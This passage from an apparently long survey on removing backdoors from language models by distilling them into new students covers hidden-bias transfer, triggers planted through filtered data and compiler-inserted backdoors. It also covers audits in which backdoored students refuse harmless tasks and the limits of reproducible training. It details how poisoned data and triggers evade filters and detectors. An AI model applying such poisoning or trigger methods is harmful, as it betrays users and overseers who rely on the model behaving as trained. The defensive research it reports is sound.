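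This is a reason for a defender to train all of the student's weights, but relying on full training would be risky. The digit classifiers pass on their skill without LoRA, and Blank and colleagues found that a weaker form of the vector's transfer can survive full training in language models. None of these studies repeated the French backdoor experiment with all of the student's weights trainable.

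*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effect builds up. How strongly a single example expresses the teacher's bias barely predicts its influence on the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Over 200 training steps, however, the average bias of a group of examples has a correlation of about 0.8 with the student's total movement towards the trait. Penalising that movement during training reduced the transfer of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which trait to penalise.

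### Students from another family

Whatever carries the trait, experiments have consistently found that this kind of transfer is weak or absent between unrelated base models. Liu and colleagues ran the owl experiment with every pairing of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. To make transfer as likely as possible, they used each student's base model to select the 10,000 sequences, out of 40,000, that expressed the bias most strongly according to that model. The table shows how often the students chose the owl.

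| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The students from other families had learned the number sequences almost perfectly, so a failure to train does not explain the low rates. The rate of malicious answers followed the same pattern for Qwen and Gemma students. Llama students hardly acquired that trait even from a Llama teacher, so their results are little evidence about whether it transfers between families.

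Dubiński and colleagues found the same with letter counting. A Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers to ordinary instructions improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. When they trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on a Qwen teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% when trained on an unmodified Qwen's answers and 9.8% before training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Nobody in these studies tested whether the French backdoor transfers between model families, though it would be surprising if it did when an ordinary skill did not.

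Blank and colleagues explain the failure by separating a steering vector's effects into those that follow from its meaning and those specific to the model. They argue that filtering out data that mentions the trait removes the effects tied to meaning but leaves the model-specific ones, which another model cannot decode. In their test, applying OLMo's vector for a trait made numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait harder to predict.

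Student and teacher may not need exactly identical starting weights to count as related. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) mentions work by Brockers and colleagues in which digit classifiers needed only compatible output layers, not a fully shared start. In Blank and colleagues' tests, vectors from each of two versions of OLMo 3, one trained for long reasoning, helped predict the other's outputs. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights should therefore count as related, even if they have since diverged.

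### Biases that do cross families

Some hidden biases pass easily between model families. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, told Gemma-3-12B to feel positively about a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and to answer Alpaca's instructions concisely. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the target or in which another language model detected even slight favour towards it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers.

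Students from other families still acquired the bias. When asked in 50 ways to name their favourite figure or religion, Llama-3.1-8B students named Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40%, while Qwen3-14B students named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. Students of an unbiased teacher never named either. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time when it was trained on data in which another model had reworded every answer.

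This looks like a different effect from subliminal learning, despite the similar set-up. It was stronger with open-ended prompts, which constrain the teacher's output less. For Catholicism, 5,000 very open-ended prompts gave a rate above 50%, while the same number of moderately open-ended ones gave less than 20%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations in pretraining between a subject and subtle patterns of wording, so a student from another family can pick them up.

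Jürß and Liò found direct evidence of such associations. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists over the dataset, subtracted the average for a clean model's answers to the same prompts, and looked for the words nearest to the result. For a dataset in which GPT-4.1 secretly favoured the United Kingdom, these included "telly", "bloke" and "Brits". With a clean version of the teacher for comparison, their best method found a word related to the bias in 97% of cases and wrongly matched other topics in 7%. Without one, the figures were 57% and 11%. The bias is therefore present in the meaning of the text, but too faint for anyone to see in a single answer. Cloud and colleagues, by contrast, could not detect the trait in the number sequences when they used another language model as judge.

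Draganov and colleagues also planted a trigger in this way. They had Gemma reword the prompts with a bias towards Reagan and answer them with a bias towards Catholicism, filtered both, and mixed the result with an equal number of clean examples. Students then favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and to a lesser degree when it mentioned the United States. This threatens anyone who trains on a stranger's dataset, but it isn't quite a failure of regeneration, where the defender chooses the prompts. Here the attacker wrote the prompts as well as the answers, and each poisoned example contained a faint version of both trigger and behaviour.

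De Muri and colleagues' common-word trigger is still the best evidence that a teacher's own backdoor can pass to a student from another model family. Its French version passed from Llama 2 to Mistral. The trigger also works through meaning, since it consists of ordinary words that both models know.

### A different base model as the independent compiler

Using a different base model for the student serves part of the purpose of Wheeler's independent compiler. Thompson's backdoor survives because the corrupted compiler helps build its successor. Similarly, starting the student from the suspect's own base model preserves weights the attacker relied on, in which faint traces of the backdoor still have the same effect as in the teacher. An unrelated base model seems to remove that route, and for a small network, fresh random weights can do the same.

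The parallel with diverse double-compiling fails for anything conveyed by the meaning of the suspect teacher's answers. Every student learns from those answers, and no choice of base model can prevent it from learning what they convey to any competent reader. A student that shared none of the teacher's associations would be immune to phantom transfer, but it would not understand the answers well enough to learn from them.

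Base models from different makers are also less independent than they seem. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models start from Qwen weights, so distilling a suspect Qwen model into one of them would be much like distilling it into Qwen itself. Other models learned from the same teacher, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models did from R1. Most large language models also train on much of the same web text.

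Knight and Leveson's finding about shared mistakes seems more troubling here than it was for compilers. Wheeler replied that the same backdoor is very unlikely to arise twice by accident. That still holds for accidental features of the weights, which depend on random starting values and the course of training, so two separately trained models are unlikely to share them. But it doesn't hold for associations that both models learned from the same text, or for a poisoned document that was in both training sets.

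None of these experiments varied how much training data two base models shared, or compared base models trained on each other's outputs with ones that were not. The available results support a limited rule that a student should not descend from the suspect model's pretrained weights. A model from another company counts as meeting this rule only if its history is known.

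## Whether a regenerated model can be shown to be clean, and what it costs

A defender who uses ordinary prompts, trains the student on text instead of probabilities and starts from an unrelated base model may still not know whether the student is clean. In Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, a defender can treat any mismatch between the second build and the suspect compiler as a warning. But a student's weights differ from its teacher's almost everywhere even when both models are clean, so a difference in weights is not evidence either way.

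### Comparing answers instead of weights

The defender can instead compare behaviour by giving the same requests to the teacher and to several students built on unrelated base models. The table lists the possible outcomes for one harmless-looking request when the hidden behaviour is refusal.

| Who refuses | Explanation if there is a backdoor | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher | The request contains the trigger, and no student inherited the backdoor | The students did not pick up the teacher's caution |
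| The teacher and the student that shares its base model | The backdoor passed through the shared weights | Both models got the habit from their base model |
| Every model | The backdoor passed through the teacher's answers | The request deserves a refusal |
| Only a student | The student learned a broader trigger than the teacher's | Training left the student with an odd habit |
| Nobody | The request does not contain the trigger | There is no backdoor |

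Each pattern has an innocent explanation, and a difference between teacher and student is usually far more likely to be innocent than to come from a backdoor. In one group of Sumit and colleagues' experiments, Qwen teachers answered 62.5% of a set of MMLU questions correctly and their smaller students 45.9%, so teacher and student must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of the questions. If they disagreed as often on users' requests, and one request in a million contained the trigger, a defender would find more than 160,000 innocent differences for each one caused by the backdoor.

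Comparing the teacher with several students narrows the search. If three students each differed from the teacher on one request in six, independently, all three would differ from it on one in 216, leaving about 4,600 requests per million to examine. The real number is probably higher, because students tend to fail on the same hard questions. Looking only for one kind of difference, such as refusals of harmless requests, would make the list much shorter, but the defender would have to guess what the hidden behaviour is.

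*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, recommends a related check for critical models, in which several providers train smaller models for comparison. These models would be better evidence than distilled students if they were not trained on the suspect model's outputs.

Agreement is weak evidence too, because randomly chosen requests rarely contain the trigger. The defender would need about three million requests to have a 95% chance of including, at least once, a trigger that appears in one request in a million.

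### How a count can miss the backdoor

Even a tester who knows the trigger can miss a backdoor if the metric is too narrow. Mansurov and colleagues first scored their student models with the usual attack success rate, which counted a reply only if it contained the planted refusal sentence word for word. Every student scored 0.0%, with every trigger and both forms of distillation. When a second language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, the same students refused up to 85.5% of triggered requests.

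The students had learned to refuse but seldom used the teacher's sentence. Some treated a harmless task, such as writing a program to predict sales, as a sensitive one. In the students built on Qwen3-1.7B, 14 of the 60 refusals prompted by the three rare triggers named the trigger as the problem. An auditor could easily mistake such a reply for a sensible check on a garbled request.

The exact sentence almost never appeared because a student had to produce every token of it. The student that refused most often gave each token of the planted sentence a probability of about 56%. The sentence is about 20 tokens long, so the probability of producing all of it is about $0.56^{20}$, or one in 100,000.

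Ignoring capital letters and punctuation did not help, because the match still needed the whole sentence. Searching for a phrase such as "I'm sorry" missed some refusals and matched some replies that were not refusals. The judge was more accurate. On the teachers, which do repeat the planted sentence, its count was within one percentage point of the exact count, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of 50 sampled replies. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 85% from 2%, but not 2% from zero.

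Sumit and colleagues deliberately scored refusals word for word, because they considered a paraphrased refusal a different behaviour from the planted one. They also found that ignoring case, spacing and punctuation hardly changed their results. That offers little reassurance about paraphrases, since the same looser matching found nothing in Mansurov and colleagues' students. Word-for-word scoring is reasonable for studying what a student inherits, but a user whose request is refused will hardly care about the wording, so a defender should count both exact and paraphrased refusals.

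### Auditing with and without the trigger

Based on their experiments, Sumit and colleagues recommend that an audit give teacher and student the same requests with the trigger, with a control string and with nothing added. They also recommend trying the trigger in more than one position and including a reference student trained on the same prompts without the teacher. Their own audit used 120 instructions in eight versions, with eight answers to each version, for a total of 7,680 answers per model.

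The choice of control sentences can determine whether a backdoor appears precise. In one experiment, the trigger was the sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." The Qwen teachers' refusal rate for the trigger was 93 percentage points higher than for control sentences about the form of the reply, such as a request to be concise, but only 17 points higher than for control sentences about outside circumstances, such as the weather on a trip. A tester who used only the first kind of control would miss that the teachers also refused many sentences resembling the trigger, and would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was precise.

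The trigger's position also matters. Some Gemma students refused most requests with "tq" at the end but few with "tq" in the middle, so a tester who tried only the middle would have judged them nearly clean. The reference student shows whether replacing the teacher would have prevented the backdoor.

All of these tests start from a known trigger, because without one there is nothing to compare a control string with. If a defender somehow knew that the trigger was a pair of lower-case letters, they could try all 676 pairs. But a defender would not know which kind of trigger to look for, and there are more than 166 million ways to choose three words from a list of 1,000. For some models, cryptography rules out any general test.

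A defender can also wait for the trigger to appear in a prompt. Wang and colleagues' method for masked diffusion language models blanks out tokens in each incoming prompt to measure how strongly each affects the predicted answer, and estimates whether someone inserted the token without regard to its context. Across 40 poisoned settings, the method caught 99.3% of triggered prompts and flagged 5% of clean ones, while the best rival defence the researchers adapted caught 54.8%. Once they had the trigger, further training cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%.

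This is a strong result when triggered prompts are fairly common. If only one request in a million contains the trigger, a 5% false alarm rate means about 50,000 false alarms for each triggered request. The method also needs a model that can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, which ordinary language models are not built to do.

### Rebuilding a model from its data

An exact comparison is possible in principle if the defender retrains the suspect model instead of distilling it. The defender would use the original training data and code, then compare the resulting weights with the suspect's bit for bit. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls for this kind of reproducible build for AI models and lists what determines the result: the code, data, settings, random numbers, software tools and hardware. Publishing everything used in training is not enough, because someone who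 follows the published procedure faithfully can still get different weights.

The main obstacle is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train neural networks split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU split them differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that training with the same data order and random seed gave different weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The resulting networks can be equally accurate overall but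 disagree on many individual examples.

They calculate with extra digits and round after each step, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally two machines' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the original trainer keeps a log of rounding directions for an auditor to copy. The auditor needed the log for only about 20 to 25 values per training step, although the trainer had to record millions.

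Both parties also store hashes (short fingerprints) of the weights at regular checkpoints. If the final weights differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through training, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need ten comparisons to find the first stretch of training where the two runs diverge. The scheme works as long as at least one auditor is honest.

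Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, applied the idea to the whole pretraining of a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software library, RepOps, introduced in *Verde* (2025), performs every sum in the same order on every machine, so the auditor needs no rounding log. Anyone can replay a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check whether the result exactly matches the published one.

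Fixing the order of additions slows training because the hardware can't use its fastest order. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this slowdown when training uses 4-bit numbers. These numbers have so few digits that their products can usually be added without rounding, in which case the order does not affect the result. The software checks whether this holds and uses exact arithmetic to redo any sum for which it cannot confirm this.

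| Work | What they reproduced exactly | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training of an image classifier and fine-tuning of GPT-2 | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step of a full pretraining run | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors | About five times slower than standard software |
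| Rhyner and colleagues | 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion weights | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12% to 61% more time per step, on larger inputs |

The overheads are not directly comparable, because each group measured against a different kind of ordinary training. Still, exact repetition is clearly becoming more common and adding less overhead. DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a method that leaves the original GPU software unchanged and reproduces its matrix multiplications bit for bit on a CPU.

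### What an exact match would show

If every step of a replay matches, the developer trained the model on the declared data with the declared method. If an attacker had secretly added poisoned examples, anyone who replayed a step that used them would find a mismatch. OPEN-1B's training had 80,957 steps, and one GPU of the type used would need more than three years to replay them all, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. Spot checks would not be enough. An attacker might tamper with only one step, which can include more than a thousand passages of text, and auditors who checked a random 1% of steps would have a 1% chance of finding it.

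A match does not show that the declared data is safe, and poisoned data is harder to find by reading than malicious source code. OPEN-1B's data consists of 332 million documents, and an attacker may need to poison only a handful of them. A reader who spent one minute on each document would need more than 600 years to read them all.

The random numbers need checking too, because a replay with the same numbers would reproduce any backdoor planted through them, such as the white-box backdoor described by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. OPEN-1B calculates all its random numbers from the seed 42 by a fixed rule, which leaves an attacker very little room to plant one.

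RepOps is proprietary, so others still have to trust it. A second team could write its own library with the same rules for ordering and rounding, which would serve much the same purpose as Wheeler's independent compiler.

None of this is possible for most suspect models, because their developers have not released the data. A defender can still make the distillation repeatable, so others can confirm that a student came from the stated base model and transfer data. Repeating the distillation would expose tampering during regeneration, but not a backdoor the student learned from the teacher's answers.

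### A compiler can put the backdoor back

A machine-learning compiler often translates a trained network into fast instructions for a particular chip before the network is used. ImpNet, an attack from 2022, applies Thompson's idea to this compiler. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by ImpNet's designers on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that a corrupted compiler can work out whether a model processes images or text and insert a suitable backdoor. This can happen even when the data, training and weights are all clean. Regeneration does not help, because the compiler will insert a backdoor into the student too.

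Other steps between training and use carry a similar risk. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* mentions reports of model files whose hidden branches appeared only when someone exported the model to a standard file format.

Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, used three unmodified commercial compilers, which reorder calculations for speed and so change a model's outputs by about a millionth or less. The researchers built models that amplify this change when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, it worked every time, while the answers to clean inputs stayed the same. Fine-tuning the models before compilation cut the trigger's success rate to between 5% and 24%, still above the 1% to 10%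 for clean models.

Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular image models, which they had not altered, for inputs whose predicted class changes when the model is compiled. They found such "natural triggers" in 31 of the models. This is less alarming given that the search began with images on which the model was almost undecided between two classes, and that the triggers were fairly large.

Diverse double-compiling could expose ImpNet, because a corrupted compiler is an ordinary program that no longer matches its source. It would not help against Chen and colleagues' attack, where the compiler matches its source and the fault lies in the model's weights. Regeneration probably would help there, since a student trained on the uncompiled model's answers is unlikely to develop the same delicate weights, although Chen and colleagues did not test this. In either case, the defender should repeat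 the audit on the compiled student, because people will use that version.

### What regeneration costs

The most visible drawback of regenerating a model is lost accuracy. Sumit and colleagues tested all their models on 798 MMLU questions, each with four possible answers. The ranges in the table cover both trigger positions.

| Family | Size of teacher and student, in billions of weights | Teacher's score | Student's score |
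|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 and 0.5 | 57.0–62.5% | 37.2–45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 and 1 | 57.0–57.7% | 44.0–44.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 1 | 55.1–56.9% | 37.2–38.0% |

These losses are larger than regeneration would normally cause, because every student was much smaller than its teacher, and a defender replacing a model would normally choose a student of about the same size. The backdoor does not seem to have caused these losses, since Gemma students scored the same whether or not their transfer data contained triggered prompts.

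A student may also gain little of its ability from the suspect model. In Mansurov and colleagues' control experiment, the clean teacher started nearly 24 points ahead of the student on ARC-Challenge, and the student closed none of that gap. De Muri and colleagues' RLHF-p student got worse, falling to its backdoored teacher's MMLU score. On that measure, the defender would have done better to skip the distillation and keep the clean Llama 2.

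More transfer data would pass on more of the teacher's ability, but it could also pass on more of the backdoor. The French rule experiment suggests this risk, because the student needed millions of number sequences to learn the rule.

The compute needed depends mostly on whether the student starts from an existing model or from random weights. Sumit and colleagues started from existing models, and all their experiments, including discarded runs, took about 300 GPU hours. Pretraining OPEN-1B once from random weights took about 32,000 GPU hours on much faster GPUs, and the result was weaker than a comparable open model trained on ten times as much text.

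A defender also needs some trusted data to check that the student is accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues recognise that cleaning is worthwhile only if it takes less work than learning from scratch. For an image classifier that anyone could train on a public dataset, the suspect model adds nothing, and the defender can train a new one without using the suspect's answers. Regeneration makes more sense when the suspect was trained on data the defender cannot get, such as a hospital's private records, and the defender has a trustworthy base model that can learn the same task from the suspect's answers.
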